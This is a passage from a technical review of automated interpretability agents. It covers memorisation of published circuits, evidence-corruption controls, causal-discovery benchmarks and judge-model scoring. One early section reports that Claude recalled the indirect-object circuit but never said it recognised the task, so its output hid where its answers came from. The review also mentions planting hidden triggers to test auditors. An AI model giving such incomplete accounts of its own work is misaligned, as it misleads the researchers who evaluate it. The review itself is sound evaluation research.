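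Even the list of components can be doubtful. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports how well parts of a network reproduce the whole network's answers on held-out examples. On a task about completing program documentation, the reference circuit scored 34 per cent, while circuits of the same size found by an automatic method averaged 37 per cent. An agent that explains the reference circuit would therefore still leave most of the network's behaviour on that task unexplained.

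### Memory and informed guessing

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, without giving it access to experiments or the web. Claude listed 16 of the 18 heads by layer and number in their published groups and gave each group's role. It also wrongly added two heads to one group. GPT-5 recalled parts of the circuit too, so both the model being tested and the model judging it had prior knowledge of the answer.

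Haklay and colleagues found this out only by asking directly, because nothing in the agent's ordinary output would have revealed it. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms. It also reproduced the published groups imperfectly, which a reader could easily take as a sign of honest work.

Guessing is harder to detect than recall. Claude said in every run that it did not know the published findings on the entity-tracking circuit. It then proposed that early heads link each object to its box, middle layers store the link, and late heads look up the queried box and copy its object to the end. This resembles the published account, even though Claude had seen only one example of the task. Researchers have explained few circuits in detail, and most of those perform tasks with an obvious solution, so a plausible guess has a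 good chance of matching the published account.

This may partly explain why the agent's experiments brought no clear gain. On planted networks, where a language model can rely less on recall, HYVE's scores did fall when Khan and colleagues removed its observation or validation stage. The two studies used different language models and tools, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Corrupting the evidence

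To find out whether Claude was using its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results on the indirect-object task. They shuffled each result at random and mixed it with the original:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original result}+\alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

Claude receives the real result at α = 0 and only the shuffled result at α = 1. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.90, and shuffling moves this value to "table". At α = 0.7, the probability is about 0.27 for "Mary" and about 0.63 for "table".

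Both systems performed well up to about α = 0.7 and much worse beyond it. The drop shows that Claude was not simply reciting the published circuit. The earlier stability could come from memory, but it could also come from careful reading, because the real pattern recurs across prompts while the false peaks may fall on a different word each time.

Worse scores under heavy noise don't show that the agent would have found the answer without its memory of the circuit. The agent is instructed to rely only on experimental results, so even if it remembers the circuit, it might abandon the right answer when the results contradict it. A more direct control would give the same language model the prompts and the list of components but no results, and score its answers in the same way. Setting α to 1 comes close to this, but Claude then receives misleading results instead of none.

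### Swapping components that share a function

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should barely change the network's behaviour. This test swaps two components while keeping the input the same, unlike an interchange intervention.

An attention head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it reads (KQ) and another that determines what it writes (OV). The team swapped each set separately and compared the network's next-token probabilities before and after. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

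$$d(h_1,h_2)=\frac{1}{2}\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\Big)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. The team measured it for every pair of heads on 40 examples.

A silhouette score then rates a grouping. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, a head scores 0.33. A head with a negative score is, on average, more interchangeable with the heads in another group than with those in its own.

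| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent: mean (best) | One pass: mean (best) | Correlation with published grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.32 |
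| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) | 0.38 |

The last column is Kendall's rank correlation between a grouping's silhouette score and its component assignment accuracy, where 1 means that both rank the groupings in the same order. The correlation is positive but modest on most tasks, and close to zero for Pythia. As a further check, the team compared one name-copying head in GPT-2 with other heads and found that the other name-copying heads were closer to it than heads from other groups were.

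The measure clearly separates published groups from random ones, but a difference in score between two sensible groupings is harder to interpret. On acronyms, the best runs of both systems scored almost twice as high as the published groups. Those runs may have found a better grouping of the eight heads, or they may have scored highest by chance among 15 attempts. Agreement with the published groups can't show which is true, because the measure was meant to replace those groups where they are wrong.

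It is also limited to attention heads and leaves out MLPs, which is presumably why the greater-than task is missing from the table. It doesn't evaluate the explanations, so a correct grouping would score just as well with absurd descriptions as with correct ones. And two heads with hardly any effect on the output would look interchangeable whatever they do. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept that doesn't address all of the problems they found.

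Other scores that need no reference answer also have weaknesses. When the right circuit is unknown, researchers usually rank candidates by faithfulness, which measures how well a circuit alone reproduces the whole network's behaviour. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* finds that faithfulness can rank a worse circuit above a better one. For automatic descriptions of single features, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the scoring pipeline, and finds that scores for individual features can be unstable even when their average is stable. An agent's average score is therefore weak evidence about whether its explanation of a particular component is correct.

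A different approach is to judge how the agent worked. *MechEvalAgent* is a set of automatic evaluators that critically review an interpretability project. Bai describes a shared format for research records, for checking whether the code follows the plan and whether the results support the claims. Judging the process could give credit for experiments that the published-findings metrics ignore. It could also catch an agent that states a remembered answer without evidence, but not one that remembers the answer and then designs proper experiments to confirm it.

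### New mechanisms for every test

Planted ground truth removes the dispute over labels, because the experimenters know what they built. It reduces the problem of memorisation but doesn't eliminate it. HYVE's planted circuits came from InterpBench, which is public, so later language models may train on it. Khan and colleagues also acknowledge that memorisation remains a concern for ordinary trained networks. Their test on Llama-3-8B used an addition circuit that other researchers had published in 2025.

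A benchmark can avoid this by generating a new mechanism for each test. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from Goodfire's causalab library, does so with a simulated laboratory. Each test has a hidden causal model whose three to seven variables are properties of a crystal, including its resonance frequency and others such as temperature and radiation. The agent receives some earlier measurements and can experiment on one crystal. It then has to predict the resonance frequency of a second crystal, which follows the same rules, from that crystal's other properties.

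At every step, the agent also writes its current hypothesis in a fixed format, listing which properties influence which others and giving an equation for the frequency. A program compares this hypothesis with the hidden model. The agent gets one score for its prediction and another for the mechanism.

The mechanism score treats each causal link as an item to find. Precision is the share of the agent's links that are correct, recall is the share of the true links that it found, and F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R). Yang and colleagues averaged each figure over 50 hidden models. These are the results for GPT-5.2-high, the strongest agent they tested, with six variables:

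| Evidence | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 observations | 90% | 0.990 | 0.316 | 0.469 |
| 20 observations | 92% | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.471 |
| 20 interventions | 82% | 0.333 | 0.304 | 0.311 |
| 5 observations and 5 interventions | 74% | 0.882 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| 5 observations and 20 interventions | 80% | 0.889 | 0.778 | 0.799 |

With 20 observations, the agent predicted the frequency correctly 92 per cent of the time but found less than a third of the links. Its precision was perfect, so it reported no false links. It found every direct cause of the frequency, so all the missing links were between other properties.

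An agent can predict the frequency in this task without knowing that radiation affects temperature. Suppose the frequency is 20 + 2 × temperature + conductivity, and each unit of radiation raises the temperature by 3. For a crystal with a temperature of 50 and a conductivity of 30, the agent can calculate the frequency, 150, without knowing the radiation. It needs the link between radiation and temperature only to predict that raising the radiation by 10 units raises the frequency by 60. An interchange intervention tests this second kind of prediction.

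Recall was low partly because observations can leave the direction of a link undetermined. Even so, the agent's correct predictions did not indicate how much of the mechanism was missing.

### What interventions and a final check changed

Adding interventions to the observations closed most of the gap. Five observations and five interventions raised F1 to 0.793, and 15 more interventions barely increased it. Prediction accuracy fell from 92 to 80 per cent, but that is a difference of six tests out of 50, which isn't enough to show that interventions harm prediction. Interventions alone worked badly for identifying the mechanism. According to Yang and colleagues, they become useful once observations have narrowed the possibilities.

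The results also depended on who chose the experiments. When the team gave GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, a well-chosen series of interventions instead of letting it choose, its accuracy on four-variable models rose from 48 to 90 per cent, but its F1 for the links fell from 0.793 to 0.728. The extra data helped it fit the equation for the frequency but didn't improve its account of the rest.

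Finding the links isn't enough either. When quadratic rules replaced linear ones on the same four-variable graphs, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 48 to 24 per cent, while its F1 for the links fell only from 0.793 to 0.736. The agent still identified roughly which properties mattered, but it got the equation wrong. Likewise, a causal graph of a network doesn't supply the equations that an executable model needs to compute expected answers.

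Many failures had a simpler cause. In failed runs, GPT-5-mini's final hypothesis often contradicted measurements it had already made. It also left about half of its available interventions unused, whether it succeeded or failed. Requiring one explicit check of the hypothesis against the collected data raised accuracy on four-variable models from 48 to 60 per cent. Before submitting its program, an agent that explains a network could likewise check the program against every swap it has already tried.

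Other hypotheses may fit the evidence as well as one that passes such a check. On four-variable models, GPT-5.2-high predicted 94 per cent of frequencies correctly, but an average of 3.62 candidate models still fitted the evidence from its experiments. These candidates are the laboratory counterpart of equivalent algorithms, and the agent could have used its remaining interventions to distinguish between them.

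### How much is guessing worth?

A score for recovered links also needs a baseline, because a random graph will get some links right. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, measured it. Their agents received noisy data on four to seven unnamed variables and could spend a small budget on interventions that fix one variable at a chosen value. A procedure that drew random graphs without looking at the data reached an F1 of 23.6 per cent:

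| Method | F1 without interventions | F1 with interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard statistical algorithm | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Random graphs | 23.6% | – |

GPT-5.4 did no better than guessing. Claude did better, but interventions did not improve its results. The language models failed to extract useful information from the interventions, although the statistical algorithm used them to determine the direction of many links it had left open. Statistical tools didn't help the language models either, and mostly led them to run more tests and intervene less.

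Random guessing scores higher on graphs with more links. Deb and colleagues found that guessing reaches an F1 of roughly ρ/(1 + 2ρ) on a graph with a share ρ of all possible links. CausaLab's six-variable models average 8.8 of 15 possible links, which gives about 0.27. If this rule of thumb carries over, GPT-5.2-high's 0.311 from interventions alone was barely better than guessing, but its 0.799 from mixed evidence was far better.

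The two benchmarks' results conflict on whether language models can use interventions, and noise probably explains some of the difference. In CausaLab's main tests, the rules are exact, so one intervention reveals the size of an effect. Deb and colleagues gave their agents only 10 to 25 noisy samples per intervention. They also tested different language models, with only one prompt design for each, so a newer model or a better prompt might produce different results.

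### From crystals to networks

Repeating a swap on the same inputs to a neural network gives the same output every time, as repeating an experiment does in CausaLab. An agent can also run thousands of swaps instead of 20. Causal discovery should therefore be easier inside a network than in a noisy laboratory.

Most other differences make the task harder inside a network. In CausaLab, the agent gets a list of named properties and a control for changing them. A network comes with no such list, so the agent would have to propose the variables and find the activations that carry each one before it could investigate how they are connected. An intervention may also appear to do nothing because other components compensate, as the backup heads did in Llama's addition circuit. Yang and colleagues tested at most seven variables, with mostly linear rules, and they describe their benchmark as a controlled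 stress test, not as evidence about causal reasoning in general. Their interventions change a property's starting value but leave the influence of its causes in place, whereas an interchange intervention overrides that influence.

A closer test would apply CausaLab's main precaution to networks. Experimenters could generate a new program at random for each trial, train a network to implement it as InterpBench does, and withhold the program and its variable names from the agent. They could then measure how much of the score comes from guessing by running a control agent that sees only example inputs and outputs.

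## Whether automation reaches open-ended tasks

Randomly generated programs would give an agent algorithms that it cannot remember, but they would still be short programs with definite answers. People mostly use language models for other things, such as giving advice, writing plans and judging arguments. "Open-ended" is the usual word for such tasks, and it covers four separate properties. Each interferes with a different step of an interchange-intervention test:

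| Property | Example | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| No short list of answers | Advising a patient | Comparing the network's output with the expected answer |
| No known algorithm | Judging whether an argument is sound | Writing the variables and rules that produce expected answers |
| Long outputs | A plan of several paragraphs | Choosing where to swap, since each new word also depends on the words before it |
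| Different mechanisms on different inputs | Finding a name in a long list | Testing one hypothesis with one average score |

A task can have one of these properties without the others. Sorting a long list gives a long output, but the algorithms are well known. Nobody can write the algorithm for answering four-option science questions, but PSI could work on them without an answer key because the list of possible answers is short.

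Two human-led studies show how much a system that proposes hypotheses may have to invent. In both, the network's answer is one or two words, usually copied from the prompt, so the only difficulty is explaining how the network produces it.

### Tracking what characters believe

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, wrote short stories about two characters who each fill a container. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The correct answer is "coffee" if the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" if it is about the bottle.

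A person might solve this by remembering who filled what. The team's causal model works less directly:

1. Give every character, container and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it came first or second of its kind.
2. At each drink, store the IDs of its character and container as an address, together with the drink's own ID.
3. When the question arrives, use the IDs of the character and container it mentions as a pointer. Find the drink with the matching address and retrieve its ID.
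4. Use that ID to find the drink again, and retrieve the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks because the network retrieves something it stored at an earlier place in the text.

To test step 4, take the story above as the base, with the question about Carla's cup. In the source, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, then Bob fills his bottle with another new drink. The question is the same. The team copied the activations at the last token from the source run into the base run, one layer at a time. The expected answer depends on what those activations carry:

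| Content of the swapped activations | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | Coffee |
| The ordering ID "first" | Beer |
| The retrieved word | Tea |

In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, swaps in layers 34 to 52 consistently gave the equivalent of "beer", the wrong answer to both questions. Swaps after layer 56 gave the equivalent of "tea" for all 80 pairs. The network therefore seems to hold a reference to the drink, then replace it with the word between layers 52 and 56.

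Another test needed more ingenuity. If the ordering IDs originate at the characters and containers, swapping them there should change the address and the pointer together, so the two would still match. The answer would then stay the same, and the test would appear to fail. The team therefore held the activations at the drinks fixed, which kept the old addresses while the pointer changed. The network then gave the other drink, as predicted, for swaps in layers 20 to 34.

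A proposer would have needed to think of ordering IDs, the possibility that the model stores two copies of them, and an experiment that changes only one copy. The human team had earlier work to draw on, since Dai and colleagues had described ordering IDs in 2024.

The team also made the task easier to analyse. Of 15 language models they tried, only three answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly both with and without sentences about who could see whom. They wrote new stories because an existing collection, BigToM, was hard to edit. In one BigToM story, someone opens a gate and releases a flood. If an edit keeps the gate shut, the flood in the rest of the story makes no sense. The team reports that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, but they used the simpler stories for their detailed tests of the mechanism's parts.

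Even there, one variable remained unclear. When a sentence states that Bob can see Carla, the network appears to use a further lookback to retrieve information about Carla. The evidence is consistent with this information being her ordering ID, but stories with two characters are not enough to determine exactly what it is.

### Finding one item among twenty

Ordering IDs work well for lists of two. Earlier studies had good evidence that language models retrieve an item by its position, but mostly from lists of two or three. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested longer lists and compared this positional mechanism with two others. A lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to find the item paired with it. A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself.

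The reflexive mechanism makes sense given that these models process text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the name comes before "tea", so the network cannot store anything about tea at the name. To answer "Who loves tea?", it has to find the name some other way.

One pair gives a different expected answer for each mechanism. In the base, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

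| Mechanism | What the swap carries over | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "Second in the list" | Jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| None at this location | – | Tea |

With 20 items in the list, the positional mechanism controlled Gemma-2-2B-Instruct's answers at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers. Many of the others were items near the predicted position, as if the network encoded position only roughly. Li and colleagues later recovered this contrast between the middle and the ends from dense groups of successful swaps.

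"Pie" is also the source's correct answer, so a location holding the finished answer would give the same result as one holding a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguished the two using a source in which Ann loves cod, a word missing from the base. A finished answer would make the network answer "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to refer to in the base. At the layer they studied, the network did not answer "cod". It did at the next layer, so it could use a word absent from the prompt.

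They then combined the mechanisms into one causal model, which gives the item at position i in the base the score

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the positions favoured by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The positional term is a bell curve centred on i_P, with a width σ that depends on i_P. The lexical and reflexive terms each favour a single item, with weights w that depend on its position. The higher an item's score, the more likely the network is to give it as its answer.

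The combined model scored about 0.95 against Gemma's real answers after swaps, on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities. The position-only hypothesis scored 0.44 because it puts all its probability on one item and is often wrong. Treating all items as equally likely scored higher, at 0.50. Replacing the bell curve in the combined model with a single position lowered its score to about 0.85.

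This causal model is less like a program that someone could write in advance, because for 20 items it has 44 adjustable numbers that the team fitted to the results of swaps. They ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, or 1.2 million in total. The score comes from combinations left out of the fitting, but many of these are close to ones used in it, so the score is better evidence for the shape of the causal model than for any claim about very different prompts.

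Adding filler sentences between the items makes the test harder. The balance between the mechanisms stayed similar when the prompt grew to about ten times its original length. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and little positional information remained in the first half of the list, except for the first item. An automatic search that used only short lists could have accepted position-only retrieval with a high IIA. A stronger proposer helps only if it also chooses inputs that might disprove its own hypothesis.

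### The argument from scale

The case for automation is that language models can propose many hypotheses for little money, computers can test them, and the hypotheses will improve as language models do. If so, the method should eventually find mechanisms that people would not think of.

HYVE's low cost per network suggests that hypotheses are cheap to generate. Testing them takes more computation, as the 1.2 million swaps show. Prakash and colleagues needed two graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and a remote computing service for the 405-billion-parameter version. Computing needs grow with the size of the network and the number of candidate hypotheses, but they would not rule out a study of one important behaviour.

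Computers can run the tests, but a person or model has to decide which experiments would test a given hypothesis. One of HYVE's language models generated the hypothesis that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words. The test it generated was to swap the component's activations at spam words, disable one neuron and look for a drop in performance. Khan and colleagues point out that this would not test the claim about earlier words.

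Hayes and colleagues mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* used Claude Opus 4.1, and Khan and colleagues got their best results from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what is possible now. HYVE was also given its circuits in advance, so its scores don't measure how well newer models would find the relevant components themselves.

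*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an agent on open-ended research. The system receives a broad request, such as improving the safety of language models through interpretability, then proposes hypotheses, runs experiments, checks the results and revises. The case studies used Claude Opus 4.7, and a comparison of proposed hypotheses used Claude Opus 4.8.

One case study used prompts that stated that someone holds a false belief, then asked either for the fact or for what the person believes. In Pythia-1B, the system identified one attention head in layer 4 that matters for reporting the belief and three later heads that matter for stating the fact. Setting the layer-4 head to zero cut accuracy on belief questions from 86 to 34 per cent and left factual accuracy at 71 per cent. Setting the three later heads to zero cut factual accuracy from 78 to 21 per cent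 and raised accuracy on belief questions to 100 per cent.

This is good evidence that different heads matter for the two kinds of question, but it is not an executable causal model. Suppose a researcher copies the layer-4 head's output from a prompt about James's belief into one about Mary's. If the head carries the believed answer, the network should report what James believes. If it carries a pointer to where the belief appears in the prompt, the network might still report what Mary believes. The label "belief head" fits both results, whereas the lookback study used prompt pairs that distinguish a pointer from an answer.

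Wang and colleagues also gave the system the main claims of 16 interpretability papers, without the papers, and asked it to test them. Human experts rated the design of its experiments at 83.3 per cent and their execution at 92.2 per cent, ahead of both Claude Code and an earlier AI research system. This suggests that agents can now test a stated claim fairly reliably, but the system did not have to find the claims itself. In the separate comparison of hypotheses, a language model rated novelty, impact and testability, none of which shows that a hypothesis is true.

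### The Oxford agenda

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a January 2026 research agenda from the University of Oxford, addresses tasks that nobody has reduced to an algorithm. Barez proposes a system that a doctor or other expert could question in ordinary language. An agent would turn the question into hypotheses about the network, find the relevant components and run tests to choose between the hypotheses. The agent would then explain the result in medical terms and, if the expert objected, change the network.

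The agenda describes future work and reports no results. It includes sensible ways to measure progress, such as planting a bias or a hidden trigger in a network and checking whether the system finds it. It also proposes counting how many hypotheses the system tests before it reaches the right one. Barez expects the full process to take a lot of computation, perhaps too much for real-time use with the largest models, and notes that experts may be scarce or disagree.

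The agenda's claim that "intervention outcomes are ground truth for interpretability" raises a more basic difficulty. If changing a component fixes an error, Barez takes this as evidence that the system had found the right component. But Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention can change the answer through a pathway the network does not normally use. A successful repair would be useful to the doctor even if the explanation that led to it was wrong. Barez acknowledges that a compelling explanation may miss the true mechanism.

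The findings of *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* on memorised analyses and disputed labels are a reason for caution about such systems, although the paper is not a reply to Barez. Planted defects would help during development, but they would not be available when a doctor asks about an unplanned error in a real network.

### A hard case: why did the model advise against surgery?

Barez's main example is a language model that advises against surgery for a 72-year-old patient. The agenda lists four possible explanations:

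- age directly counted against surgery
- age raised a general estimate of risk, which counted against surgery
- age brought to mind what the model had learned about outcomes for elderly patients
- age, symptoms and medical history combined to produce the advice

The first two are easy to write as causal models if the prompt asks for "yes" or "no" and describes only age and heart disease. In the age model, one variable records whether the patient is over 70, another records heart disease, and either is enough for "no". In the risk model, a single variable is true if the patient is over 70 or has heart disease, and the answer is "no" when it is true. These are equivalent algorithms, but swaps at a location L can distinguish them:

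| Base | Source | L carries age | L carries overall risk | L has no influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 75, healthy heart | Aged 40, heart disease | Yes | No | No |
| Aged 40, healthy heart | Aged 40, heart disease | Yes | No | Yes |
| Aged 40, healthy heart | Aged 75, healthy heart | No | No | Yes |

The first two pairs together distinguish all three possibilities. Barez suggests testing similar patients, a young one with many risk factors and an elderly one with few, but by observing how strongly a component responds. An interchange intervention adds evidence that the network uses that response. A current language model could probably write both causal models and all the pairs.

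The explanation based on remembered outcomes is harder because it needs a variable for the typical outcome of an operation at a given age, and a table of values for that variable. Age might count against a hip replacement but hardly at all against cataract surgery, which is routine in old people. A table from medical statistics might not match what the network learned. An investigator could ask the network for these values, but Barez cites evidence that language models' descriptions of their reasoning often differ from the computation behind their answers.

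The hypothesis "several factors combined" gives no expected answers until someone writes a rule for combining them. A weighted sum is an obvious choice, and a computer could fit the weights to the network's answers. With ten factors, the network could compute any of 1,012 partial sums of two to nine factors on the way to the total, and each is a possible intermediate variable. Automation would help here because a computer can try all of them, which a person wouldn't do. The result would still depend on having the right ten factors, and a real medical record does not come with a list of them.

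Counterfactual pairs also become harder to write for open-ended tasks. Changing a patient's age from 75 to 40 in a full case history may conflict with a mention of retirement or grandchildren. If the edit changes those details too, swapping activations between the two versions may transfer information about more than age.

Suppose the model answers as it normally would, with several paragraphs of advice, and the swap replaces "over 70" with "under 70" in the base run. The age model predicts that the advice will favour surgery. It doesn't predict whether the text will still mention that the patient is 75, which alternatives it will offer, or how confident it will sound. To predict the full text, the hypothesis would have to generate text itself, which in practice means including another language model. It would then no longer be a small causal model that people can read.

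There is also no obvious place to make the swap. If the researcher changes only the activations at the end of the prompt, the network can still attend to the patient's age in the prompt while generating the second sentence. If the researcher repeats the swap for every new word, each word of the base answer must be matched to a word in the source answer. The fiftieth word might be "operation" in one answer and "however" in the other, and there is no reason to expect the network to represent the same variable at both. Researchers can avoid this matching problem by swapping activations only where the prompt mentions age, but the network may compute the variable of interest at a later word.

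The test therefore works for the decision but not for the reasons or the rest of the text. An investigator can still learn from the decision alone, for example, that age affects it separately from other risks, which would answer part of the doctor's question.

### Scoring free text with a judge model

An investigator can extract a decision from several paragraphs by asking a second language model to classify them as for surgery, against it or neither. The second model replaces the function τ in the formula for IIA, so its mistakes change the score.

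Let p be the true IIA. Suppose the judge correctly accepts a share s of the successful swaps and wrongly accepts a share f of the failed ones. The measured score is then

$$m=s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

With s = 0.95 and f = 0.10, a hypothesis with a true IIA of 0.90 scores 0.865, and one with a true IIA of 0.50 scores 0.525, so the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.34. Testing more pairs doesn't reduce the average error. If people label a random sample of the answers, the investigator can estimate s and f, and then estimate the true IIA as p = (m − f)/(s − f), where m is the measured score.

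This correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for every hypothesis, which may not be true. If the swapped text recommends surgery but also discusses the risks of old age at length, a careless judge might classify it as advice against surgery. Such errors would count against a correct age hypothesis more than against a rival that predicts no change. The judge should therefore not be told which hypothesis is being tested or what answer it predicts, and the labelled sample should include examples from every kind of swap.

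Published figures give a rough idea of how reliable such judges are. For HYVE's role descriptions, Khan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.76 for agreement between language-model and human scores, compared with 0.83 between two people. For task descriptions, the figures are 0.80 and 0.96. Wang and colleagues found larger differences when the judgement required expertise. Human experts ranked the group's system first in all nine research topics, while the judge model ranked it first in five. The group suggests that experts notice subtle errors of method that language models miss.

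Deciding whether a text recommends surgery is probably easier than either task, but deciding whether its argument changed in the way a hypothesis predicts could be harder. People may also disagree about whether the argument changed that way. If they do, no labelled sample can provide a clear value for s or f.

### Limits that depend on the proposer

A better language model could make fewer coding errors, write tests that cover the whole claim, edit a case history without leaving contradictions, and try hundreds of partial sums. It might also detect that position-only retrieval fails in the middle of a list and propose a mixture of mechanisms. Such mixtures, along with ordering IDs and pointers, are now in the literature, so a proposer can reuse them on tasks where nobody has tried them. The obstacles that these improvements address are serious today, but they all concern thinking of a hypothesis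 or a test and carrying it out correctly.

Even a perfect proposer might not find a short algorithm for giving medical advice, because the network may not have one. If the network relies on thousands of associations that apply to different patients, an accurate causal model could be almost as hard to read as the network itself. A shorter model would have to leave out some cases, as the combined models of Pîslar and colleagues do when they assign inputs to the trivial hypothesis. Better proposals might show how many cases a short model can cover.

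A proposer also can't settle which features of a long answer matter. Someone has to decide whether a changed recommendation counts as success if the reasons stay the same, and a doctor and a safety auditor might reasonably disagree. Wang and colleagues recommend that people set the research goals and the criteria for success, even though their system can run without them.
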